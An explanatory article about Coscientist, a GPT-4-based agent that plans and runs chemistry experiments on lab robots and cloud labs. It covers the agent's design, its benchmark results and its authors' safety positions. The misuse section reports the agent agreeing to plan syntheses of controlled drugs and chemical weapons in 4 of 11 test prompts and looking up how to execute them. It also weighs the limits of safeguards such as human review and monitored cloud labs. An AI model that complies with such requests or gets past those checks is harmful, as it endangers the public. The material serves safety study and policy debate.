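# Coscientist and its authors' view on autonomous AI agents running cloud lab experiments

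## What Coscientist is and what it did in the laboratory

Coscientist is a software system that plans chemistry experiments and writes the code to run them on laboratory robots. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes built it at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in the spring of 2023. It is built around GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March of that year. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text and code in reply to a prompt. Coscientist is an early example of an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that chooses its own next step until a task is done.

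Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes first described Coscientist in a preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), on 11 April, four weeks after GPT-4 was released. The peer-reviewed version, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues' *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023), appeared in Nature on 20 December, with Ben Kline of the company Emerald Cloud Lab as a fourth author. From the preprint onward, the authors also tested how people might misuse such a system, and they have since taken positions on who should run one and where. Those positions rest on what the system could do in 2023, which was impressive for its time but narrower than some of the publicity suggested.

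### Cloud labs and the origin of the project

A cloud lab is a laboratory where robots and technicians run experiments that scientists specify remotely in code. IET's *Automated cloud lab will handle all aspects of daily lab work*, a news article from the British engineering institution, describes the routine at Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL), a commercial cloud lab then in South San Francisco. A scientist sends samples to the facility and designs the experiment in the company's command-based software. Robots and technicians carry out the steps, and the data go to a cloud server. The commands are part of ECL's own programming language, Symbolic Lab Language (SLL).

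Carnegie Mellon University, whose alumni founded ECL, announced a $40 million academic lab on the same platform, with more than 100 types of instrument. The university expected to finish it in summer 2022, but it opened in spring 2024, after the Coscientist work was over.

Gomes, who started his research group in January 2022, said in a March 2026 Scientific American interview, *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, that he had worried his colleagues would not use the cloud lab. Chemists would have to write code for experiments they would never physically touch, and he joked that organic chemists in particular think of the lab as their kingdom. When GPT-4 came out, one of his students sent round screenshots of the technical paper, and Gomes thought it was a prank. Soon afterwards he woke at six in the morning with the idea that a chemist could type a request in plain English and have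 the model write the code. The project therefore began as an interface for people who do not program, and its autonomy followed from the way the team built it.

By 2026, Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry linked more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud labs, presumably including the one that opened in 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has made the Foundry a node in a national network of such laboratories, with up to $20 million in funding over four years, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*. The university is still working on the programming problem that bothered Gomes. Its *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement* describes a project in which AI agents, instead of engineers, write the instructions for each instrument and test them on a virtual copy of the lab first.

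### The Planner and its four commands

The main module of Coscientist is the Planner, a GPT-4 chat session. Its system prompt, the fixed text that precedes any conversation, gives it four commands: GOOGLE, PYTHON, DOCUMENTATION and EXPERIMENT. A user types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". The Planner answers with a command, other software executes it, and the result goes back to the Planner as if the user had sent another message. The Planner then issues its next command, and this loop continues until it has run the experiment. The agent is little more than this loop. The preprint's version of the prompt also included instructions to reason about actions, search the internet and calculate all quantities before running the reaction.

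GOOGLE passes a question to the Web searcher, a second language model, which turns it into search queries, opens the resulting pages and compiles an answer. PYTHON runs calculations without a language model, inside an isolated container so that unexpected code cannot damage the host computer. DOCUMENTATION retrieves the relevant parts of a machine's manual. EXPERIMENT sends the finished code to the machine or, if no machine is available, gives a person a written procedure.

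Error messages return to the Planner like any other output, so it can correct its own code. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues described this as the system's most remarkable reasoning ability. During one calculation, the Planner wrote code that used SymPy, a Python package that wasn't installed. After receiving the error, it rewrote the code in basic Python. The new version ran but printed nothing, because the Planner had written it for an interactive session, so a third version added the missing print statement. Competent programmers make such fixes many times a day, but either error might have stopped a chemist who cannot program.

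The DOCUMENTATION command had the hardest task. GPT-4's training data, which ended in September 2021, included some information about common laboratory software, but the model had no knowledge of SLL. Instead of retraining it, the team gave it relevant sections of the manuals. An OpenAI program called ada converted each section into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When the Planner sent a query, ada converted that too, and the software retrieved the sections nearest to it.

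SLL required an extra step. Boiko and colleagues prepared embeddings for 114 ECL experiment functions, each of which orders one kind of procedure. A request such as "analyse a mixture to see what is in it" retrieved functions that might suit it, and the system chose one. A separate GPT-4 model then condensed that function's documentation, keeping the exact syntax. The Planner used the condensed version to write its order in SLL, a language it had not seen before it received this documentation.

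### The run at Emerald Cloud Lab

Most of the cloud-lab work in the Nature paper was done without running laboratory instruments. In one retrieval test, the search over the 114 functions found suitable ones in every case the authors tried. In another, they supplied a catalogue of 1,110 samples held at ECL, and a search term such as "acetonitrile" returned all the relevant entries.

The paper describes one experiment that ECL actually ran from Coscientist's code, an analysis of a caffeine standard by high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC). HPLC pumps a dissolved sample through a packed column so that its components come out at different times. A standard is a solution of known content that laboratories use to check instruments. The Planner wrote a valid call to the HPLC function, and ECL executed it. ECL's own software chose the column, the liquids that carry the sample, and the gradient,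 which is the schedule for changing the mix of those liquids. These are most of the decisions a chemist would make when designing an HPLC method.

The result was also flawed, because an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Boiko and colleagues took this as a reason to develop automated quality control for cloud labs, and added that better results would need follow-up experiments in which the agent looked up and refined the settings itself. The run shows that GPT-4 could order a real experiment in a language absent from its training. It provides very little evidence about whether an agent can design experiments in a cloud lab, because it was a single run on a sample of known content, with the technical choices left to the vendor.

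Kline works for ECL, and Gomes later joined the company's AI advisory board. The authors state that the experiments and conclusions came before that appointment.

### The reactions on the team's own robot

Coscientist became known for chemistry it ran on an Opentrons OT-2 in the team's own laboratory. The OT-2 is a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between containers. The team began with food colouring and a plate of 96 small wells, and asked Coscientist to draw shapes such as a red cross, a blue diagonal and a yellow rectangle. Gomes told Scientific American that the first request was to draw something cute, and the robot drew a fish.

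In the next, harder exercise, three wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and the system had to find out which colour was in which well. The Planner had the robot prepare small samples, requested absorption measurements from a plate reader and wrote code to find the wavelength that each well absorbed most strongly. It identified the colours, but only after the researchers prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light. Stoughton's article for the NSF, *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, links this exercise to the partnership with ECL, but the Nature paper presents it with the OT-2 and does not mention ECL there.

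The main test was a pair of reactions that join carbon atoms using a palladium catalyst. Both use an aryl halide, which in its simplest form is a benzene ring carrying an iodine, bromine or chlorine atom. The Suzuki reaction couples it with a boronic acid, and the Sonogashira reaction couples it with an alkyne. Chemists have used both reactions since the 1970s, and pharmaceutical companies rely on them heavily.

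The researchers filled one plate with phenylboronic acid, phenylacetylene, four aryl halides, two palladium catalysts, two bases and a solvent. They then asked Coscientist to run both reactions. The Planner searched the web for conditions and proportions, chose its reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. About half of the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia. According to Stoughton, the design took less than four minutes.

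Coscientist's choice of reagents varied from run to run. In the run the preprint reports, it chose bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira, with triethylamine as the base and the more modern of the two catalysts. In other runs it preferred a nitro-substituted iodobenzene because of its high reactivity, or bromobenzene on the grounds that it is less toxic than the iodides. The list of available reagents was short but included unsuitable options, and across repeated runs Coscientist never made the obvious mistake of selecting phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction.

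To make the task harder, the team required a heater–shaker module that Opentrons had released after GPT-4's training data ended. The Planner's first program used a wrong name in its instructions to the module. The Planner then consulted the OT-2 documentation, corrected the name and produced a program that ran. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the documentation search is useful, because the Planner needed the manual to fix the protocol and complete the reaction.

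Boiko analysed the mixtures by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC-MS), which separates the components of a vaporised sample and identifies each one from the masses of its fragments. The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes that matched biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave one at 12.92 minutes that closely resembled the reference for tolane, also the expected product. These results show that the products formed, but not whether the procedure made them efficiently.

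People carried the plates between instruments. Boiko and colleagues acknowledged this but maintained that "no human decision-making was involved". That is fair for the steps between the request and the finished program, but the chemists had decided what went on the plate. Carnegie Mellon University announced the result as the first chemistry experiment designed, planned and executed by a non-organic intelligence, which others have contested. The manual step now looks dated, because in August 2026 Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduced a shared specification through which AI agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel.

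### Planning syntheses without a laboratory

Two further sets of results involved no new chemistry. In the first, the authors asked several language models for a procedure to make each of seven compounds: acetaminophen, aspirin, benzoic acid, ethyl acetate, ibuprofen, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. They scored each answer from 1 (wrong, or not following instructions) to 5 (very detailed and chemically accurate) and counted anything under 3 as a failure.

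GPT-4 with web search got the top score in every trial for four of the seven compounds. It was also the only system to score a 3 for ibuprofen, which every model without search got wrong. It did worse than some of the others on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, which the authors thought might be because those compounds are so common. The older GPT-3.5 with search gave poorer results, mostly because it did not follow the instructions for formatting answers. Boiko designed and graded the test, and the authors concede that such grading is subjective. The advantage of search on the harder compounds is too large for subjective grading to explain, but small differences between models are not evidence that one is better.

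### The optimisation game

The second set of results concerned improving reactions that work but give little product, which takes up much of a working chemist's time. Somebody has to find the combination of ligand, base, solvent and so on that gives the most product. Boiko and colleagues turned this search into a game using two published datasets, one of Suzuki reactions and one of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions (which join carbon to nitrogen), in which other chemists had already measured the yield for all combinations. The model proposed a combination with a chemical explanation, was given the measured yield and proposed again, up to 20 times. Twenty guesses covered 5.2% of the possibilities in the first dataset and 6.9% in the second.

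A raw yield is hard to interpret, because 60% may be excellent for one reaction and mediocre for another. The authors therefore used a measure called normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − mean yield) / (maximum yield − mean yield)

Suppose the combinations in a table have an average yield of 40% and a best yield of 90%. A guess that yields 75% scores (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 35/50 = 0.7. The best combination would score 1, an average one 0, and one yielding 20% would score −0.4. The authors also tracked the best score so far, the normalised maximum advantage. It can never fall, and it rises even with random guessing, so it is informative only when compared with the same measure for another method.

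The baseline was Bayesian optimisation, the established statistical approach. It fits a model to the yields seen so far, predicts a yield and an uncertainty for each untried combination, and uses both to pick the next experiment, balancing exploitation (trying combinations with high predicted yields) against exploration (trying combinations with very uncertain yields).

On the Suzuki data, GPT-4 scored higher than Bayesian optimisation, both on individual guesses and on the best result so far. GPT-4's first guesses were better when it was given ten random yields in advance, but it ended at the same best score without them. GPT-3.5 mostly failed to put its answers in the required format. On the Buchwald–Hartwig data, GPT-4 did about equally well whether it received the compounds as names or as SMILES strings, which write a molecule's structure as a line of text.

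The authors acknowledged some of the comparison's weaknesses. Bayesian optimisation stayed near zero on individual guesses, which may only mean that it was exploring more, so they advised readers to rely on the best-so-far curve. They also could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen the datasets in training, but argued that its first guesses would have been better if it had. That is a reasonable argument against GPT-4 having memorised the tables. It is a weaker argument against GPT-4 having learned from extensive published discussion of the same reactions, though some would consider that ordinary knowledge of chemistry.

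Gomes's group returned to the question two years later with a much larger test. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) compared 18 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with six versions of Bayesian optimisation and with random selection. They used six datasets, including the sources of both 2023 games, and ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments for every method on each dataset.

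The leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five datasets with a single goal. Their lead was greatest where good conditions were rare, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models won by a wide margin on the Buchwald–Hartwig data. Bayesian optimisation performed strongly on the Suzuki yields, where the language models compared less favourably with it than in 2023. The two tests are not quite the same, since the 2025 search covered the reacting compounds as well as the conditions, but the 2023 result looks less secure as evidence about the two methods in general. On another Suzuki dataset, random picks came close to the maximum, so a good score there meant little.

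Bayesian optimisation kept its advantage on the sixth dataset, where the goal was to raise the yield of one product while suppressing another. The dataset often held several conflicting measurements for the same conditions, and MacKnight and colleagues suspect that the language models gave too much weight to a single good result. Several models improved when the researchers put the original chemistry paper in the prompt.

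In the 2025 study, the language models also did well on a set of amide couplings so recent that it was unlikely to be in their training data, which suggests that they were drawing on general chemical knowledge rather than memorised results. They also sampled more widely than the Bayesian methods. The authors measured this with Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 for a method that always picks the same option to 1 for one that spreads its picks evenly. Random choice also samples widely, but the language models' wide sampling came with better yields.

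Some models also proposed the same experiment more than once, despite instructions in the prompt not to. Models with many repeats tended to settle on mediocre conditions early, and in a real laboratory every repeat would have used up material and time. Bayesian optimisation excludes repeats by design, and the authors think a simple software check would do the same for a language model.

MacKnight and colleagues advise chemists to use language models for well-studied reactions with many discrete choices and few good answers. They still recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings such as temperature, or for unfamiliar chemistry. All six datasets were lookup tables whose best entries the researchers knew beforehand, and they say the crucial next step is a trial on reactions whose best conditions are unknown.

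## The authors' misuse test and the safeguards they asked for

A system that can plan a synthesis of aspirin from a one-line request might also plan one for a nerve agent. Boiko and colleagues discussed this in the preprint as a dual-use problem, in which a tool or finding can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. They tested how the system handled requests for illegal drugs and chemical weapons, proposed safeguards, and withheld their code.

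### The test with 11 prompts

The authors tested whether the agent would plan in-depth syntheses of drugs from Schedules I and II of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, the two most tightly controlled classes, and of compounds from a list of known chemical weapon agents. They submitted the compounds under common names, systematic names, registry numbers and SMILES strings. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the preprint warns readers not to try.

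In four of the 11 cases (36%), the agent offered a synthesis and looked for documentation on how to run it. It refused the other seven requests. It refused heroin and mustard gas immediately, but the other five only after searching the web for more information about the compound.

Boiko and colleagues called the 36% figure alarming, but they were more worried about how the agent refused. They thought someone intent on misuse could easily get around the refusals, and that the agent was less likely to recognise a compound as dangerous if it was not already known. The preprint describes no separate module for checking requests, so the refusals presumably came from GPT-4's training.

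The 36% is a very rough figure. Even if the prompts were a random sample, which the authors do not say, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 65%. Eleven prompts are also too few to show whether the type of substance or the way it was named affected the results.

The test measured whether the agent would produce plans, not whether the plans would work. Elsewhere in the preprint, its plan for the sweetener aspartame left a methyl group off the product, so some of the four plans may have been wrong too.

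The test also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the agent adds to what a person could find alone. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, including MacKnight and Gomes, later argued in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that evaluators should consider what a model contributes beyond existing tools such as search engines. They cite two small studies in which people with access to leading models in mid-2023 did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with search engines alone. They caution against treating those studies as definitive, especially for later models.

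Unlike a search engine, an agent can pass its plan to a machine. In the four cases where Coscientist agreed, it had begun to look up how to do that. This is probably the test's most important finding, and it does not depend on the exact percentage.

Refusal rates also vary greatly between models. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) asked four models a set of questions, mainly about controlled substances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, while Mistral's model attempted to answer them all. These rates can't be compared with Coscientist's because the questions were different, but they suggest that an agent's caution could depend heavily on the model it uses. Noever and McKee also wanted to measure how often models refuse legitimate scientific questions, which the 2023 test could not do because every compound on its list was dangerous or controlled.

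### The four recommendations

Since the refusals depended on the model, the authors asked the companies that make models to make the strongest possible efforts on safety, naming OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic. They also asked physical scientists to help these companies develop guardrails, which are technical or procedural measures meant to stop people from using a system for harm. By early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all released models with additional safeguards against biological misuse.

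Four further recommendations concern the agent and the people who run it. Boiko and colleagues presented them as a minimum:

1. Keep a human in the loop, so that a person reviews and approves potentially sensitive experiments before they run. Specialists should oversee what the agent does in the physical world.
2. Use a separate machine learning model to recognise harmful new compounds before their structures reach the language model.
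3. Keep the web sources and manuals that the agent relies on accurate and up to date.
4. Protect the system against intruders and tampering with measures such as encryption and access control.

The authors did not test whether any of these measures would have stopped the four plans. Human review looks the most promising, because a chemist would recognise most of the substances on the list. But if the agent decides which experiments are sensitive enough to review, a request involving a dangerous compound it doesn't recognise would not reach the reviewer. Having a person review every experiment would avoid this but lose much of the time saved by automation.

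Gomes later told Chemistry World, the magazine of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, that new tasks with unknown risks need a human in the loop, whereas something that chemists have done hundreds of times is safe. He added that nothing prevents people from running Coscientist fully autonomously. A task's familiarity is a sensible guide to the risk of accidents but a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because chemists have known for decades how to make many controlled drugs.

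A model that recognises harmful compounds could fill part of that gap, but it would itself be a dual-use tool. The preprint's first example of dual use is a model for predicting toxicity that could help someone create new poisons. Anyone who used such a model as a filter would have to protect it as carefully as the agent.

The advice on data quality addresses failed or unsafe experiments more than deliberate harm. It was reasonable for a system that relied so heavily on Wikipedia. Access control keeps out strangers but does little to stop an authorised user with bad intentions.

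MacKnight and Gomes held much the same position a year later. Pannu and colleagues' possible safeguards for AI in biology include controlled access to new models, review of autonomous experiments before they run, and secure, controlled environments to run them in.

### The argument for monitored cloud labs

The preprint's position on where agents should run takes up only two sentences. Boiko and colleagues state that "fully monitored cloud labs remain a safer choice than simply remote-connected machines", and that the safety systems of the major cloud lab companies add a layer of protection. Written out in full, with the unstated steps included, the argument goes roughly like this:

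1. An agent will sometimes agree to plan something harmful, and its refusals are unreliable.
2. A plan does no physical harm until someone or something carries it out.
3. The operator of a fully monitored cloud lab screens orders, monitors the work and controls the equipment. A machine that is merely connected to a network has no such operator and runs whatever valid code it receives.
4. The same agent is therefore safer when its orders go through a monitored cloud lab.

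This argument is attractive because it does not rely on the language model. Suppose an agent agrees to 36% of harmful requests and an operator catches 90% of the resulting orders. Only 3.6% of the requests would then lead to an experiment. This assumes the operator is equally likely to catch every order the agent lets through. If unfamiliar compounds get past both the agent and the operator, the operator's check adds much less protection.

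Gomes gave another reason in *Breaking Boundaries*, an interview for the podcast The Cognitive Revolution recorded soon after the Nature paper came out. He said that a cloud lab records everything, so its operator can trace where an experiment came from. He said that ECL had its own safety checks, but that this was "definitely not enough" and he wanted much more effort from AI engineers and the big AI companies.

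The Coscientist work provides almost no evidence for or against the claim, because the authors did not observe an attempt at misuse under either of the arrangements they were comparing. The misuse study stopped at planning, so none of the four plans reached an operator who might have rejected it. The one experiment that ECL ran for the Nature paper was the caffeine analysis, which no reasonable screening system would block. The Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions ran outside any cloud lab, on the team's own OT-2, but the researchers supplied and handled the plates, so that machine wasn't unmonitored either.

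The argument also leaves out a way cloud labs could increase the danger. Someone who wants to make a dangerous substance needs equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Pannu and colleagues observe that these barriers are falling, partly because cloud labs sell researchers remote access to automated machines. The preprint lists a similar effect as a benefit of Coscientist, which could let people with limited resources or expertise run complex experiments. A cloud lab with weak screening might therefore be more dangerous than a robot in a garage, whose owner still has to obtain the chemicals and know how to handle them.

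Another difficulty is that people who intend harm can choose where to work. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gomes praised Opentrons for making very affordable liquid handlers with open hardware and software. These qualities make the machines useful to small laboratories, but they also give anyone a cloud lab would turn away an alternative. Monitoring at cloud labs protects against careless users and misuse by the labs' own customers, but it does not cover experiments run elsewhere.

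Controls on materials would apply no matter which machine someone used. Pannu and colleagues recommend such controls for biology, where regulators could require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. They consider this screening essential but insufficient, because some individuals, groups or countries would not comply.

The authors' claim is still plausible as a comparison between two ways of running the same agent, because having a competent operator check orders is better than having nobody check them. How much better depends on how many harmful orders the operator catches, which the authors did not measure.

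### Changes in the Nature paper

Safety is much less prominent in the peer-reviewed Nature article than in the preprint. The preprint's abstract ends with a promise to discuss safety implications and propose measures against misuse, and its main text includes the study, the recommendations and the appeal to companies. The Nature abstract does not mention safety, and the article's discussion has one short paragraph on it, which refers readers to a "brief dual-use study" in the supplementary information.

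The wording in Nature is also milder. The authors wrote in the preprint that systems like theirs raise "substantial concerns" about safety and dual use, but in Nature they wrote of "potential concerns" in an otherwise very similar sentence. The Nature paper's main text gives no figures from the misuse test and does not repeat the claim about monitored cloud labs. The 36% figure comes from the preprint.

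The authors still appealed for safeguards, however. Pannu and colleagues quote from what they call a security supplement to the work, in which the authors "strongly believe that guardrails must be put in place". The shorter discussion is also not good evidence that the authors had become less worried. The team cut a section in which the agent tried to invent a cancer drug as well, and Gomes explained in the Cognitive Revolution interview that preprints are drafts and that the section distracted from the main story. The safety material may have moved for the same reason. Someone who reads only the Nature article, though, will not learn that the agent agreed to more than a third of the harmful requests.

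### The decision to withhold the code

In April 2023, Boiko and colleagues wrote that they were withholding data, code and prompts because of safety concerns, and would release them in later versions of the work. In December, however, they stated in Nature that they would publish everything in full only after the US had developed regulations on AI and its scientific applications.

The authors put a simpler version of Coscientist on GitHub, a website for sharing code, along with the outputs used in their quantitative analysis. They cautioned that this version might not produce the same results. The journal's reviewers could use the full system through a web application, which let them check the claims without receiving the code.

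In the same statement, the authors told readers that they could reproduce the outcomes with publicly available frameworks for building agents. Reproducibility is important for a scientific paper, but here it weakens the safety argument for secrecy. If other people can build an equivalent system, withholding the original only delays them. The authors could reply that the delay is still useful, and that their prompts and test results might help a malicious user more than a general framework would. Gomes said in the podcast that the things that worried him most were not available anywhere.

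The authors may also have had a commercial reason to keep the code private. The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence to enhance chemistry research* (2023) reports that Boiko and Gomes were building a startup to commercialise the technology. The Nature paper names the company as aithera.ai and says it focuses on the responsible use of AI for research. There is no evidence that the startup motivated the decision, and the authors had already cited safety in April, when they declared no competing interests.

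The condition probably looked more achievable in late 2023 than it does now. Nature accepted the paper on 27 October, and three days later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order told federal agencies to develop standardised evaluations of AI systems, with hazardous biological capabilities among the priorities. Gomes called it a very good path forward.

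However, the order evidently did not satisfy the authors' condition, because they still withheld the code when the paper appeared in December. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked Gomes under what circumstances he would release it. Gomes said he did not know how to give an answer he would be comfortable with. He said he'd had trouble sleeping for months over what the system might make possible, and he did not want to release it without the kinds of guardrails his team had put in place. The published condition was therefore less definite than it sounded, and Gomes might not have considered new regulations sufficient on their own.

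President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, required officials to review all agency policies, regulations and other actions taken under the revoked order.

Congress has not yet filled the gap. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. By 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals on the most advanced models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would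 also require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

Some federal oversight exists without a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These measures might loosely count as the development of US regulations on AI. They don't clearly meet the other half of the condition, on scientific applications, because they apply to the companies that build models and not to laboratories that connect agents to their instruments.

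It is unclear whether the full code has since become public. Gomes did not mention a release in his March 2026 interview with Scientific American, in which he said it was up to society to minimise the downsides of new technology. Keeping the code secret probably offers much less protection than it did in 2023, when a chemist who wanted an agent like Coscientist had to build most of it from scratch. Agents can now operate liquid handlers through a published specification, and models far more capable than GPT-4 are widely available.

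## What Gomes and his group have said since the paper

The Cognitive Revolution released its long interview with Gomes on 12 January 2024, about three weeks after the Nature paper. Gomes was very enthusiastic about AI in science, and his main worry was that people would misuse it. He and his co-authors have since written and spoken more about whether chemists can trust these systems. Several of them have also taken roles in companies that build, host or test AI for science.

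### The case against curbs on development

Gomes told the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, that nobody should try to limit the development of language models, because tools are neither good nor bad and "it's all about intent". He wanted the technology developed fast, and he had no doubt that work at OpenAI and the other big labs would help to reduce the dangers. He did not explain how. One possibility is the separate model for spotting harmful compounds recommended in the preprint. But better language models also give malicious users better plans, so his argument works only if the defences improve at least as quickly.

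Gomes accepted some limits, however. He defended Anthropic against critics who found its model Claude too careful, and defended Google for not releasing its systems right away. He also praised the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. His own group released a version of Coscientist but withheld much of what worried him most. He seems to have opposed limits on research but accepted limits on release and use. He feared that one serious case of misuse would turn people against the technology and its benefits.

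If the danger lies in intent, safeguards should focus on who is asking and why. A toxicologist and a poisoner might send the same order, and neither a language model nor a cloud lab can detect their intent, so the operator has to judge the compound and whatever it knows about the customer.

Gomes compared the work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus or other organism more capable, for example better at spreading, to learn what threat it could pose. He acknowledged that such research is controversial and did not recommend it, but said that it can reveal what is possible and that frameworks exist for handling it. The comparison suits the authors' misuse test, which looked for dangerous behaviour to warn people about it. It fits less well with his opposition to curbs, because a framework for risky research is of little use unless it can sometimes stop an experiment.

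Labenz also asked about runaway self-improvement, in which an AI system that could do research might improve the design of chips and models and so speed up its own progress. Gomes said he was not worried about that, "at least in the now", and was much more concerned about what people could already use. He was talking about the models of early 2024, and he did expect that a future model with enough computing power would be able to build a system like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, from scratch.

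He thought people were wrong to dismiss the risks because they had seen similar scares in cybersecurity, and also wrong to predict doomsday, and he was impatient with both groups.

### Autonomy and cloud labs in the 2024 interview

Gomes said the team had wanted the first version of Coscientist to work autonomously, carrying out a task once the user had stated it. A conversational mode came later. He gave the example of a biologist who needs to attach a fluorescent tag to cancer cells but doesn't know the chemistry. Coscientist could run the procedure if the biologist had suitable robots, or guide them through it at the bench if not. He also thought remote laboratories would let people keep doing science while caring for a child or parent.

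He was more cautious about how much of chemistry a machine could take over. He said Coscientist was "not a silver bullet" and sometimes made stupid mistakes. Robots still handled solids badly, and published methods leave out some of what chemists do at the bench. He disliked the hype from earlier advocates of automation and said medicinal chemists would still be needed. He also mentioned an unpublished comparison in which Coscientist wrote working code for a task in about four minutes, while a very good researcher's code still would not run after 15. A single comparison shows little about experiments in general, but it fits the project's original purpose of sparing chemists the programming.

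He called cloud labs "paradoxically" useful for safety because of their records. He considered ECL's checks insufficient but did not say what they lacked.

Labenz also told Gomes that, while testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, he had asked it to write code for ECL, and it invented a realistic-looking syntax. He had found no ECL documentation online and wondered whether the company had been prudent to keep it private. Gomes replied that much of it, if not all, was online when his team built Coscientist. The caffeine run showed that an agent with access to the documentation can write valid orders, so ECL had to rely on its own screening rather than on obscurity.

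Gomes also said that Coscientist can use any hardware it has documentation for, and that experiments in his own laboratory often did not go through a cloud lab. So the group did not treat the preference for monitored cloud labs it stated in the preprint as a rule for its own work.

### The 2025 Perspective

In June 2025, MacKnight, Boiko, Gomes and three colleagues published *Rethinking chemical research in the age of large language models* in Nature Computational Science. It is a Perspective, or opinion article, and makes a broader argument about language models in chemistry.

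Gomes and his group advise chemists to use language models in "active" environments, where the model works with tools and data. In a "passive" environment, the model answers from what it learned in training. The abstract of *Rethinking chemical research in the age of large language models* describes the models as potential "active scientific partners". It also describes their performance as hard to evaluate and lists reproducibility, data privacy and bias as ethical issues.

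Gomes and MacKnight explained the distinction between passive and active models in a question-and-answer article by Smith (2025), *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*. A passive model may hallucinate, producing something false but plausible, such as a synthesis that does not work. An active model can search the current literature, check chemical databases, calculate properties with specialised software or run the experiment. They said this would make the researcher "more like a director of AI-driven discovery", who chooses the questions, interprets the results and makes the creative leaps that Gomes thought AI could not make.

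The Coscientist experiments support part of this argument. GPT-4 with web search was the only system to get a passable score for ibuprofen, and the Planner needed the manual to operate the heater–shaker. But access to instruments also makes mistakes more serious, because an agent connected to a robot may carry out a bad procedure that a chemist reading it on a screen could reject.

In the 2023 misuse test, the agent searched the web before five of its refusals, but it also used its tools to look up how to run the syntheses it agreed to plan. An active environment could therefore make an agent better at both recognising dangerous requests and fulfilling them.

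In Smith's article, Gomes and MacKnight discussed safety mainly in terms of error. A model might give instructions to mix incompatible chemicals, or misread a molecular structure and change the result completely. These errors can happen without anyone intending harm, so the claim that everything depends on intent leaves out a hazard the group considers serious.

### How chemists could come to trust an agent

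Gomes and MacKnight said that the biggest obstacle to adoption was whether chemists trusted the models, and that existing tests were not good enough to settle that question. Many tests only check whether a model can retrieve facts. They wanted tasks based on information published after the model's training, so that it could not simply remember the answer. For agents, they also wanted to test whether the system picks the right tools in a sensible order and adapts when a tool fails. They wanted human experts to judge the results alongside the automated scores, because a fixed test can miss subtle errors in chemical reasoning.

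Coscientist had already faced small versions of these tests when it had to use a module newer than its training data and rewrite code that had failed. The published examples show that it can recover from such failures, but a systematic version of the tests would show how often it does.

The group's 2025 comparison of language models with Bayesian optimisation, which included two co-authors from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, was partly an attempt to address the problem of trust. MacKnight and colleagues had the language models give a reason for each experiment they proposed, which Bayesian optimisation does not readily provide. They also released Iron Mind, a website where people can play the same optimisation games as the algorithms and language models. The site records every choice so researchers can compare a model's strategy with a chemist's. MacKnight and colleagues hope this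 will reassure chemists who are sceptical of "black box" recommendations.

Agreement with experts would be useful but limited evidence, because a model can give a convincing chemical explanation that had little to do with how it made its choice. Language models will also sometimes have to disagree with chemists if they are to find conditions that chemists would miss. In those cases, the measured yield, which Iron Mind also records, is a better test.

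### "Trust but verify"

In the March 2026 Scientific American interview, Gomes said researchers should treat language models as tools, not oracles, a comparison he had also made in Smith's article. He advised them to check a model's output before accepting it, and summed this up as "trust but verify". He was particularly concerned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. He attributed it to training in which human ratings reward the model for being helpful, and said it is a problem "if you don't know what you don't know".

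This is good advice, but it is hardest to follow for the people Coscientist was supposed to help most. Gomes described a student who joined his group in 2024 with no programming background and, with help from language models, soon took over the computational side of research projects. Faulty code often fails visibly, but the biologist with the fluorescent tag may have no such warning that a chemical procedure is dangerous, and would need a chemist or an independent safety check.

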